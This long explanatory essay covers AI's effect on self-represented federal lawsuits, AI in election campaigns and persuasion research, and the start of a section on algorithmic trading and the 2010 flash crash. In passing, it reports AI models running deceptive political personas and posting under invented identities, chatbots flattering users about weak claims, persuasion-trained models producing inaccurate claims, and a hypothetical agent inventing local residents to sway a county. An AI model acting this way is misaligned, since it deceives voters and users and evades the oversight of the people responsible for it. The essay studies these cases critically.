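Most of the evidence on government offices being flooded with submissions consists of officials' impressions and a few yearly totals. The US federal courts keep much better records. For every civil case, they note who filed it, whether a lawyer took part, what it concerned and how it ended. They also keep a docket, a dated log of each motion, response, order and hearing.

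*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) draws on records of more than 4.5 million civil cases since 2005 and 46 million docket entries. It excludes prisoners' cases and mass product-liability suits, which follow different patterns. Self-represented (*pro se*) cases made up about 11% of the remaining cases for almost twenty years, but 16.8% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. They averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in fiscal 2025.

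Nearly all of the increase comes from plaintiffs without lawyers. Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer almost doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant had none fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Plaintiffs, unlike defendants, choose to go to court, so this is what one would expect if starting a case had become easier. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so if some of the new plaintiffs would once have hired a lawyer, other represented cases took their place.

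### Simple and complex cases

If AI makes legal documents cheaper, self-representation should grow most in cases where preparing documents is most of the work. Shah and Levy sorted 86 types of case by how often people handled them without a lawyer before AI. The 48 "simple" types include civil rights (51% self-represented), foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The 38 "complex" types include insurance (5%), product liability (4%) and patents (3%). The self-represented share rose steeply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one.

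They reason that a person hires a lawyer when the lawyer's value to her, *V*, is greater than the lawyer's price, *p*. *V* includes both extra winnings and saved effort. If AI reduces *V* by *a*, the people who stop hiring lawyers are those whose *V* was between *p* and *p* + *a*. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and is worth $5,500 to someone with an employment claim. If a chatbot reduces that value by $1,000, she files alone. Someone with a patent case, for whom a $100,000 lawyer is worth $200,000, would still hire the lawyer after the same reduction.

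The comparison is weaker than it looks because it groups case types by their earlier rate of self-representation. Anything that raised the rate by half in every type of case would take one type from 30% to 45% but another only from 4% to 6%, which would look almost flat on a chart. Docket entries provide a better test. In simple cases without a lawyer, the number of entries in the first 180 days rose by 48%, from 16.4 per case to 24.3, while in complex cases without a lawyer it stayed at about 19. A recession might bring more people to court, but it is less clear why it would increase the number of entries in each simple case by about half.

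### Correcting for unfinished cases

By the second quarter of 2025, docket entries per court in the first 180 days of all self-represented cases were 158% above their pre-AI average. Entries per case rose by 38%, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87% (2.58/1.38 = 1.87). Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers, by 23%. These figures come from the 54 of 94 federal districts that publish full docket data.

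The 180-day limit deals with a problem that affects any study of recent lawsuits. Suppose half of all cases take six months and half take eighteen, and the records stop in December 2025. Cases filed in 2020 lasted a year on average. Of those filed in early 2025, only the six-month cases have ended, so the courts would seem to have become twice as fast. Shah and Levy therefore choose a window of *W* days and keep only cases filed at least *W* days before the records stop. The share finished by day *t*, for any *t* up to *W*, is then

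*G*(*t*) = (kept cases that ended within *t* days) / (all kept cases).

Every case in the calculation has had the same 180 days to finish, but the calculation leaves out how slower cases end.

Within that window, self-represented cases end about as often as they did before the pandemic. Among those that ended, dismissals rose from 60% before AI to 63% afterwards, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and defeats fell from 19% to 13%. Self-represented parties still won less than 1%. Dismissals and defeats together fell from 79% to 76%, whereas they should have risen if easier filing had mostly attracted hopeless claims.

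To test for AI use directly, Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% (36 complaints) in early 2026. Sampling error alone could put the 2026 figure anywhere from 13% to 24%. The sample also mixes complaints by lawyers with those by self-represented plaintiffs, and has too few of the latter, so the results show that AI text has spread through federal complaints but not that the new self-represented plaintiffs are the ones using it.

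Shah and Levy call their study descriptive because everyone gained access to each AI model at the same time, so they had no unaffected courts for comparison and could only compare the present with the past. They write that they do not identify a causal effect, but that the pattern is hard to explain unless AI played some part. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they describe a "large, rapid, technology-driven increase".

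### A second analysis

Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se*, published in June 2026, examined about 2.8 million filings since 2008. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% after it, with 22.3% in the final quarter. To separate a sudden jump from a change of trend, the paper uses an interrupted time series, which in its basic form is

*share* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*D*(*t* − *T*),

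where *t* is time in quarters, *T* is the release of ChatGPT and *D* is 0 before it and 1 after. The jump, *b*₂, was about one percentage point, small enough to be chance. The change of slope, *b*₃, was 0.73 points per quarter, on top of an earlier trend of almost zero. A technology that spreads gradually would produce such a curve, although a slow social change could as well.

Part of the rise comes from a changing mix of cases, because a larger share now comes from districts and case types where self-representation was always common. The odds that a plaintiff had no lawyer were about 1.6 times as high after ChatGPT's release as before, but 1.36 times as high once Cohen-Sasson adjusted for district and case type. AI may still be the cause, since it may have brought the extra cases into those categories.

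Cohen-Sasson also scored 12,842 complaints for signs of AI writing. Unlike the mixed Pangram sample, these all came from self-represented plaintiffs. The score rises with sentences of similar length, varied vocabulary and words that AI models overuse. After ChatGPT's release, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints, but by only 4.3 points among those on court forms, which leave less room for AI prose.

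Flagged complaints contained more legal citations than unflagged ones from the same period, but judges dismissed a larger share of them, 61.1% against 53.6%. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI is better at adding citations than at setting out the facts of a particular dispute, and that chatbots tend to agree with users who overrate their claims. Unfinished cases may explain some of the gap. Flagged complaints became more common over time, so they are newer on average, and quick dismissals are overrepresented among newer cases that have already ended. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges the general problem but does not measure outcomes within a fixed window, as Shah and Levy do. Even if the whole gap is real, flagged complaints made up only about one in six of the finished cases compared, so they would raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one percentage point, which is compatible with the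 nearly stable outcomes in the other study.

### The Georgetown critique

After a New York Times article drew attention to Shah and Levy's results, Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objected that they had blamed AI without considering other causes. Its main alternative is economic hardship. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. But they would be defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship could still produce self-represented plaintiffs, such as people who fight a foreclosure or an error in their credit record.

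Fee waivers offer a rough check on whether financial strain explains the increase. Filing a federal case costs $405 unless the plaintiff swears that she cannot pay. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with the paper's filing counts, this implies that cases with waivers rose by about 31% and other self-represented cases by about 72%. The very poor therefore account for a minority of the increase. But many people who can pay $405 cannot afford a lawyer, so financial strain may still have contributed.

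Estimates of the rise in self-represented filings around the Great Recession differ. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's data as showing a 42% rise between 2008 and 2012. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts cites official figures showing a rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. The 2025 total was 79% above the long-run average, so economic hardship alone could explain it only if hardship had a much larger effect than it did in the Great Recession.

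Georgetown Law also points to the federal government's retreat from enforcement. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had frozen new litigation. People these agencies once protected may now be suing for themselves. The retreat cannot explain how the rise began, because the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, four months before the administration changed. But it could explain some of the later increase. More than half of the increase over the long-run average came in fiscal 2025, in the consumer and civil rights cases where both explanations would predict it.

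The objection that filings were already rising from 2021 is weaker, because the early rise was a recovery from the pandemic. In one of the two databases that Shah and Levy use, which gives somewhat higher shares than the other, the self-represented share of cases fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021 and returned to 14.1% in 2022. It then rose to 17.1% in 2024 and 19.9% in 2025.

Georgetown Law notes that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram, an AI detector, did not include legal text, and that such tools are more likely to flag writing by non-native English speakers. The 800 older complaints do test Pangram on legal text, and one false alarm among them is a very good result. But lawyers wrote many of those complaints, so they are a poorer test for immigrants who write their own. Lightly edited AI text can also escape detection, which would make the true share higher than 18%.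 The critique wrongly describes all 1,600 documents as self-represented filings and treats them as the core of the study, which rests mainly on millions of case records.

The last complaint is that the study blames poor people for the strain on the courts, but its findings are fairer to the litigants. Shah and Levy report little evidence of weaker cases and show that lawyers' cases have become busier too. The remedies they discuss would add capacity to the courts without restricting who may sue. They do invite the complaint, however, by opening with a magazine editor's description of AI-written submissions as "a room of screaming toddlers".

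Their account of Vermont shows that a surge in filings can consist of reasonable claims. Self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, almost all from immigrants asking a judge to make the government decide their long-delayed applications. One online guide advised applicants to have Microsoft's Copilot draft the papers and to pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check them. Faster decisions by the immigration agency would have made most of these lawsuits unnecessary.

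The timing of the rise, the text of the complaints and the busier dockets make it likely that AI contributed substantially. But Tashea's central objection still holds, because nobody has shown how many of the new cases would have been filed without AI.

### Why a court cannot adjust like a business

In February 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received five times its usual number of submissions, many of them written by AI, and temporarily stopped accepting stories. A business facing such a surge can also hire staff or raise its prices. Federal courts cannot simply stop accepting cases, and only Congress can add permanent judgeships, which it last did on a large scale in 1990. Judges must read self-represented complaints generously and look for a valid claim behind clumsy wording, so these cases tend to take more of their attention. According to Shah and Levy, the judiciary's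 guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI.

The courts have kept up so far. The number of self-represented cases that end within 180 days has roughly doubled, from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000. Nobody has measured how the courts are doing this. Staff may be working longer hours, or judges may be spending less time on each case. Docket entries don't show how much work was done, since one entry can represent anything from a minute's work to a week's. Total civil filings are only about 14% above their pre-AI average, because most cases still involve lawyers. But if the courts are already near their limit, long delays could appear suddenly, as in any queue.

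State courts may be under more strain than federal courts. They handle over 90% of American civil cases and have lower fees and simpler rules. Shah and Levy expect the effect to be larger there, but they have not yet measured it.

### Sanctions and duties to check

Judges have responded mainly to the quality of AI-written filings. In one Ohio case that Law360 Pulse describes, a plaintiff filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case. The defendant's lawyer thought the plaintiff had a viable claim and would have recovered something if she had had a lawyer.

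Several states now require court filers to check AI-generated content. *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* (LaGrone, 2026) reports that lawyers and self-represented litigants in Florida must certify that what they cite exists and is accurate. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a similar duty, under which judges can end the case of anyone who ignores it. The Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026) reports that a Pennsylvania committee proposed in October that all filers thoroughly review AI-generated content and certify that they have done so. Those who fail to comply could face penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal. Comments closed on 24 November, and the state's supreme court will vote on the committee's final version.

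These duties could slightly slow filing as well as improve it. Flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample have a median of six citations per thousand words, so a 5,000-word complaint would contain about thirty. Checking them by hand at ten minutes each would take five hours. But a litigant can tick the box without checking, and an AI tool with access to a legal database can check citations itself. As such tools improve, false citations should become rarer and the duty will take less effort to meet, but it does not limit the number of accurate filings.

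The federal judiciary has not managed to agree on a narrower rule, proposed Rule 707, which concerns AI output offered as evidence without an expert to explain it, such as a facial-recognition match. The rule would not affect AI-written complaints. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, records that after three years of study the committee did not recommend action and sent its draft for further work. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

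### Who owns the rule

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faced a similar surge and rewrote its rules before its next round. Its two previous editions had each drawn about 800 papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them, and that the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions or more for 2027. STOC limited each author to five papers, ended anonymous submission, made every paper public and required a 20-to-30-minute video talk by a human author. Its *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The 99-member committee voted to adopt the rules as experiments, and the conference's steering committee approved them. The public list now shows 1,665 papers, about twice the earlier number, though there might have been more without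 the rules.

STOC could act quickly because the people who were short of time also wrote the rules, and because nobody has a right to speak at a conference. Authors it wrongly rejects can publish elsewhere. Courts consult widely before they change their procedures, because a person they wrongly turn away may lose their home. Changing a rule tends to take longer when it protects more people and when more bodies must agree to the change.

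| Rule | Who can change it | Pace so far |
|---|---|---|
| STOC's submission rules | The programme committee, with its steering committee's approval | In place for the next yearly round |
| Duty to check citations in Pennsylvania | Seven state justices | Proposed in October 2026, comments closed in November |
| Ban on federal judges drafting opinions with AI | The federal judiciary | Interim guidance issued in 2024 |
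| Federal rule on AI evidence | Several judicial bodies in turn, with Congress able to object | Study began about 2023, in force no earlier than 2029 |
| Number of federal judges | Congress | Last large increase in 1990 |

Courts find it easiest to change what they ask of litigants and hardest to add judges. Among the ways to increase capacity, relaxing the judiciary's own limits on AI is probably the quickest. Shah and Levy suggest doing this, or sending more simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the district judges. They also raise the possibility of a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI. Creating it would require an act of Congress.

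### If an agent conducts the whole lawsuit

Self-represented litigants who use AI still manage their own cases. Law360 Pulse describes Nan Zhong, a software manager who approached about 80 lawyers and organizations before suing four universities for racial discrimination without a lawyer. He uses AI to draft briefs and find flaws in his opponents' filings, and has partly defeated a motion to dismiss. An AI agent could also track deadlines, answer each motion, demand documents from the other side and file an appeal, leaving Zhong only to read occasional summaries.

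Agents are not yet reliable enough to handle most lawsuits from start to finish. If a lawsuit takes fifty steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes all fifty correctly only 36% of the time, and one missed deadline can lose the case. Someone with no other way to sue might accept those odds. As reliability improves, self-representation should spread to complex cases, where the need for months of sustained work has kept it rare. Self-representation in complex cases has stayed nearly flat so far, and a rise would be an early sign of this change.

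Agents could also make settlements rarer. In the standard economic model, the two sides can settle when

(*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *J* < *c*₁ + *c*₂,

where *J* is the amount at stake, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each would spend by fighting on. Suppose $20,000 is at stake, the plaintiff believes her chance is 50% and the defendant puts it at 30%. Their disagreement is worth $4,000. If each would spend $5,000 on lawyers, both gain by settling. If agents reduce that to $500 each, they have only $1,000 to save and may well fight on. Agents that flatter their users would widen the disagreement. Honest ones might narrow it to, say, 42% against 38%, which is worth $800, and a settlement would be possible again.

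The duty to check citations would work poorly if an AI agent prepared the filings. It depends on the signer having read the document, but the agent would write and check the complaint, then give the litigant a box to tick. The court could still punish her for false citations, however liability for an agent's acts is settled. But her signature would be weak evidence that she understood or even wanted each filing.

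A court would learn more from a short conversation with the litigant, much as STOC's videos are meant to help reviewers. Fifteen minutes for each of the 41,490 self-represented cases of 2025 would take about 10,400 hours, or an average of 110 hours a year in each of the 94 districts. That is under three weeks of one judge's time, and a magistrate judge could hold the conversations by video. They would also help people who explain themselves better in speech than in writing, though some would need an interpreter or time off work. With ten times as many cases, the conversations would take more than half of one judge's working year in each district.

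## Election campaigns and AI-generated political content

Voters can't question the sender of a political message the way a judge can question a litigant about an AI-written filing, so election rules rely on labels that show how a message was made and on penalties for deception. The January 2024 New Hampshire robocall tested the penalties, and the November 2026 US midterm elections tested the labels.

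### The New Hampshire robocall

An AI robocall mimicking Joe Biden went out two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. According to Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, the call used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and suggested that anyone who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November. The League of Women Voters, a civic group that later sued, alleged that the caller ID imitated a prominent local Democrat's. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the call.

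The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, reacted first, ruling within three weeks that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law that restricts automated calls. The law's wording was broad enough that it needed no amendment. In May 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, the FCC proposed a $6 million fine for Kramer, its first involving generative AI, and a $2 million fine for Lingo Telecom, the company accused of transmitting the calls. Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its callers' identities more strictly.

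The courts took longer to reach a decision. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that a jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge. His lawyers had argued that the voter suppression law did not cover the primary because the national Democratic Party had not approved it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it.

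Three voters and the League also sued Kramer and the companies involved under the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall law and state election law. Two of the companies settled through the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) and acknowledged that the call could have intimidated voters. Kramer never appeared in the case, and in November 2025, 22 months after the call, the judge ordered him to pay the three voters $22,500. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refuses to pay that or the FCC's fine.

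The harm was direct and the culprit confessed, but the penalties against him personally have achieved little. Penalties worked better against companies that had a business to protect. Nobody has shown how many voters stayed home, and Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes.

The FCC can also loosen its rules quickly. Associated Press' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) describes a request by the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organizations use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones. Laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but callers would no longer need people's consent beforehand.

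### Ordinary use in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns and groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The $187 million is still less than 2% of all campaign advertising spending, which Dale Leal (2026) puts at more than $10 billion in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.

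The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, counted AI ads three times during the campaign. Its reports *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) give the May and September figures, and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the October figures.

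| Count published | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | $20 million | 48% |
| September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 27% |

These percentages imply that only about nine of the 56 ads added between September and October had a disclaimer. Some of the decline in labelling may reflect researchers getting better at spotting unlabelled ads. But the true share of unlabelled ads is probably above 73%, because the project found some AI ads by searching for disclaimers and must have missed unlabelled ads whose images looked real. Unlabelled ads also had larger budgets. In September, they made up 69% of the ads and 78% of the spending, an average of roughly $550,000 per ad, compared with roughly $350,000 for labelled ones.

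An unlabeled AI ad isn't necessarily deceptive. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, such as a handshake (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). In California, one candidate appeared as Batman and another as a gladiator (Amos, 2026, *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*), which viewers were unlikely to mistake for news footage.

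The best-known ad of the campaign was harder to classify. Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis at a desk. Rogelberg calls Talarico's monologue in the ad fabricated, whereas Dale Leal writes that it puts his real statements in an invented scene. After 20 seconds, a notice appeared stating that AI had generated some of the video. Viewers who read it would know that the pictures were false, but not which of the words were Talarico's.

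### What the disclosure laws required

No federal law required a label on AI-generated political content. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* counts more than 30 states with some law on AI in political advertising as of June 2026. Most of these laws require a visible or audible disclaimer on deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata. Some states ban certain deepfakes outright.

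Many ads fell outside these laws. The Texas law covers only state races in the last 30 days before a vote, as Common Dreams points out, so it did not apply to an earlier deepfake of Talarico, who was running for federal office. A bill to remove the 30-day limit and require disclosure failed in the state legislature. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork of state laws for many of the missing labels.

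States that require labels often treat satire more leniently, which can lead to disputes. In New York, Democrats asked officials to investigate a Republican campaign's unlabelled ad, which the Republican defended as satire, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). Oregon investigated Jonathan Lockwood, a candidate for Congress, over a series of AI videos. OPB (2026) describes the case as a test of a two-year-old law, but Lockwood had already lost his primary by then.

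Even when voters see a label saying that AI wrote a political message, the label may not make the message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans policy arguments written by AI. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, whether they were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. Most participants believed the label, but knowing that an AI wrote an argument apparently gave them little reason to reject it. A label on a fake video is more informative, because viewers learn from it that an event did not happen as shown.

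### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, then discussed it with one of 19 language models, which argued for one side. The statements covered 707 issues. A typical conversation lasted about nine minutes.

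On average, the models moved opinions by about nine points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than a point to the persuasive effect. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. With such training, a small model anyone can download became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a company's safeguards on its own chatbot offer only limited protection.

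Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and figures, but the methods that made them do this also made them less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rely on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points, and nearly a third of its claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, and a model pushed to produce more claims may just invent more of them.

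People are harder to persuade when they already know a lot about a candidate. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested this before the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by around ten points.

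### From an experiment to an election

An experimenter pays people to take part, but a campaign must find voters who are willing to argue with its chatbot. The average change across an electorate is roughly

*r* × *e* × *d*,

where *r* is the share of voters who have the conversation, *e* is its immediate effect and *d* is the share of that effect left on election day. If 2% of voters talk to the chatbot a month before the election, with an effect of nine points of which 40% lasts, average opinion moves by 0.07 points on the 100-point scale. Few of those small movements would change a vote, and the other side can run a chatbot too.

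Such a small effect could still decide a very close race. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes out of nearly six million. But nobody could prove that AI had caused it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of *δ* in a party's vote share, an ideal randomized trial needs about

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*²

voters in each of two groups, where *p* is the party's share. For an evenly split electorate and a change of a tenth of a percentage point, that is four million voters per group. A real election has no control group at all.

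The midterm results are weak evidence for the same reason. Talarico won despite being one of the year's most deepfaked candidates. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists are still learning how to use AI after heavy losses. Republicans bought most of the AI ads and lost in many places, but they might have lost by more or by less without the ads.

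Earlier research on campaigns gives better grounds for scepticism. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that contacting voters in a general election has, on average, almost no effect on whom they choose. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation Reloaded?*, argue that false content was already plentiful before generative AI, and that low demand limits its influence. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust and never see the rest. AI ads may also be less appealing. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes research in which consumers preferred ads made by people. Strategists quoted by The Express Tribune (2026), who earn their living from campaigns, think that political AI ads work.

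The sceptics are probably right about the midterm ads, most of which came from openly partisan sponsors and had to compete for attention. But their case is mainly about persuasion, and a campaign can also do harm by making voters doubt everything. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may decide not to believe anything. That would damage elections even if no fake changed a vote, because voters would also doubt true reports of a candidate's corruption. There is no good measure yet of how much the midterms increased this distrust.

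### The forecast of AI swarms

A fake person who had spent months chatting in a local gardening group would find it easier to get people's attention and trust. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) forecast that one operator will be able to run thousands of such personas. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions and work across several platforms with little human supervision.

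The main danger they describe is a false impression of public agreement. People reasonably treat many independent opinions as better evidence than one. In a simple model, each independent supporter multiplies the odds that a reader gives to a claim by some number *L*, so that after *n* supporters

odds after = odds before × *Lⁿ*.

Suppose a reader thinks a plan for a new bridge has a 20% chance of being sound, and each supporter she hears from multiplies her odds by *L* = 1.2. One supporter raises her estimate to 23%, and twenty raise it to 91%. If one operator runs all twenty accounts, she has heard only one opinion, and her estimate should be 23%, or lower if the operator is paid. The posts can mislead her even if they are all polite and free of false claims. Real readers trust strangers less than this model assumes, but operators give personas long histories to overcome that distrust.

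Parts of this forecast have already happened. In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a commercial influence operation had used its model Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. Claude decided when each account should comment, like or share. None of the content went viral. The same month, moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that University of Zurich researchers had posted well over a thousand AI-written comments on the forum under invented identities. Members had argued with these accounts for months without knowing that AI wrote the comments.

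Both cases came before the article in *Science*, and no complete swarm seems to have been confirmed in an election since. The midterm figures can't show whether one was used, because the Wesleyan Media Project tracks paid ads and a swarm doesn't need to buy any. The claim that a swarm could change many opinions is also still a projection, and an earlier, human-run campaign gives reason to doubt it. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election and found that 1% of users received 70% of the exposure. Most of those users were already strongly Republican, and the researchers found no measurable change in attitudes or voting. To change many opinions, a swarm would have to be much better at reaching undecided people.

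### Rules for ads and callers, applied to personas

Labelling rules for political ads assume that a sponsor makes a particular item and that voters can recognise it as campaign material. Most state labelling laws would not cover an AI-run account posing as a retired nurse who complains about hospital closures, because the nurse is not a deepfake of a real person and the operator buys no airtime. Even if each post had a label, readers would not learn that the same operator ran five hundred other accounts. California has had a more suitable rule since 2019, which forbids using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about its artificial identity. This rule applies to the account as well as to any single video. It would work if operators obeyed it, but those who run swarms of such accounts depend on hiding that the accounts are artificial.

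Warning voters more often about AI may also make them more likely to disbelieve real videos. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that general warnings about deepfakes had this effect and did not help people recognise fakes.

To penalize a caller, investigators must find him and prove what he intended. They traced the New Hampshire call partly because it passed through phone companies, which keep records. Someone abroad who runs a downloaded model leaves fewer traces. A fine deters a person who cares only about money if the amount, multiplied by the chance that he pays it, exceeds what he expects to gain. With a 1% chance of payment, a $6 million fine has an expected cost of $60,000, about a tenth of the average spending on one AI ad in the October count.

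Intent would be harder to prove if no campaign worker had chosen the message. Suppose a consultant gives an agent a budget and asks it to weaken an opponent's support in one county, and the agent, on its own, invents local residents. The consultant may never have seen what it wrote in their names. New Hampshire prosecutors failed to convict the organizer of the call even though he had admitted organizing it and they had a recording.

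Duties on intermediaries such as platforms would transfer better to more autonomous systems. A platform can see when accounts share devices, follow similar schedules or support one another suspiciously often, whether a person or an agent writes the posts. It could limit new accounts' reach or ask suspicious ones to prove that a real person is behind them, much as Lingo agreed to check its callers. Such checks would need to protect people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents, and agents will get better at imitating ordinary behaviour. Platforms could introduce the checks within months without a new law, but they earn money from activity and may not want to investigate it closely. The Express Tribune notes that Meta and X label some AI content but have dropped professional fact-checking in favour of notes written by users, and a swarm of agents could write those notes too.

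## Financial markets, where machines already act on their own

A stock exchange knows which broker sent every order, so it has a much easier job than a social media platform looking for fake crowds. It has also had longer to adapt, because computer programs have handled most US share trading since the late 2000s. These programs trade far too fast for anyone to approve each trade, and exchanges and regulators have rewritten many of their rules for them. This makes finance the best existing test of whether an institution can govern machines that act on their own.

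### Systemic risk in its original sense

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the system spreads until banks, markets or payment services can no longer function, harming households and companies outside finance. A bank failure becomes systemic if the bank's lenders fail too or if everyone who owns similar assets has to sell at once, but not if depositors get their money back and other banks carry on.

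Forced sales can spread losses even among firms that have no dealings with one another. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of bonds, $90 million of it bought with borrowed money, and its lenders let it hold at most ten times its own money. If bond prices fall by 2%, the fund's own money drops from $10 million to $8 million. It may now hold only $80 million of bonds, so it must sell $18 million of them. Those sales lower the price further, which pushes other funds to their limits. Limits that are sensible for each lender together turn a small fall into a large one. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes a mild case, in which hedge funds that were cutting their borrowing seem to have helped push up French government bond yields, though little of the stress reached other markets.

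### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a commissioner of the US futures regulator CFTC, describes a day when bad economic news from Europe had unsettled investors. By mid-afternoon, sellers were struggling to find buyers. One investment firm then set out to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth over $4 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

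The firm left the sale to a program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If nervous traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000 in a minute, the program sells 4,500 in the following minute, even though no new buyer has arrived.

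The joint report that CFTC staff and the stock market regulator, the SEC, published that September gives the sequence in New York time:

- At 2:32 p.m. the program began selling. Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much. They built up about 3,300 contracts.
- Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of these while the large program kept selling, and the E-mini fell by about 3%.
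- In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
- At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's computers automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

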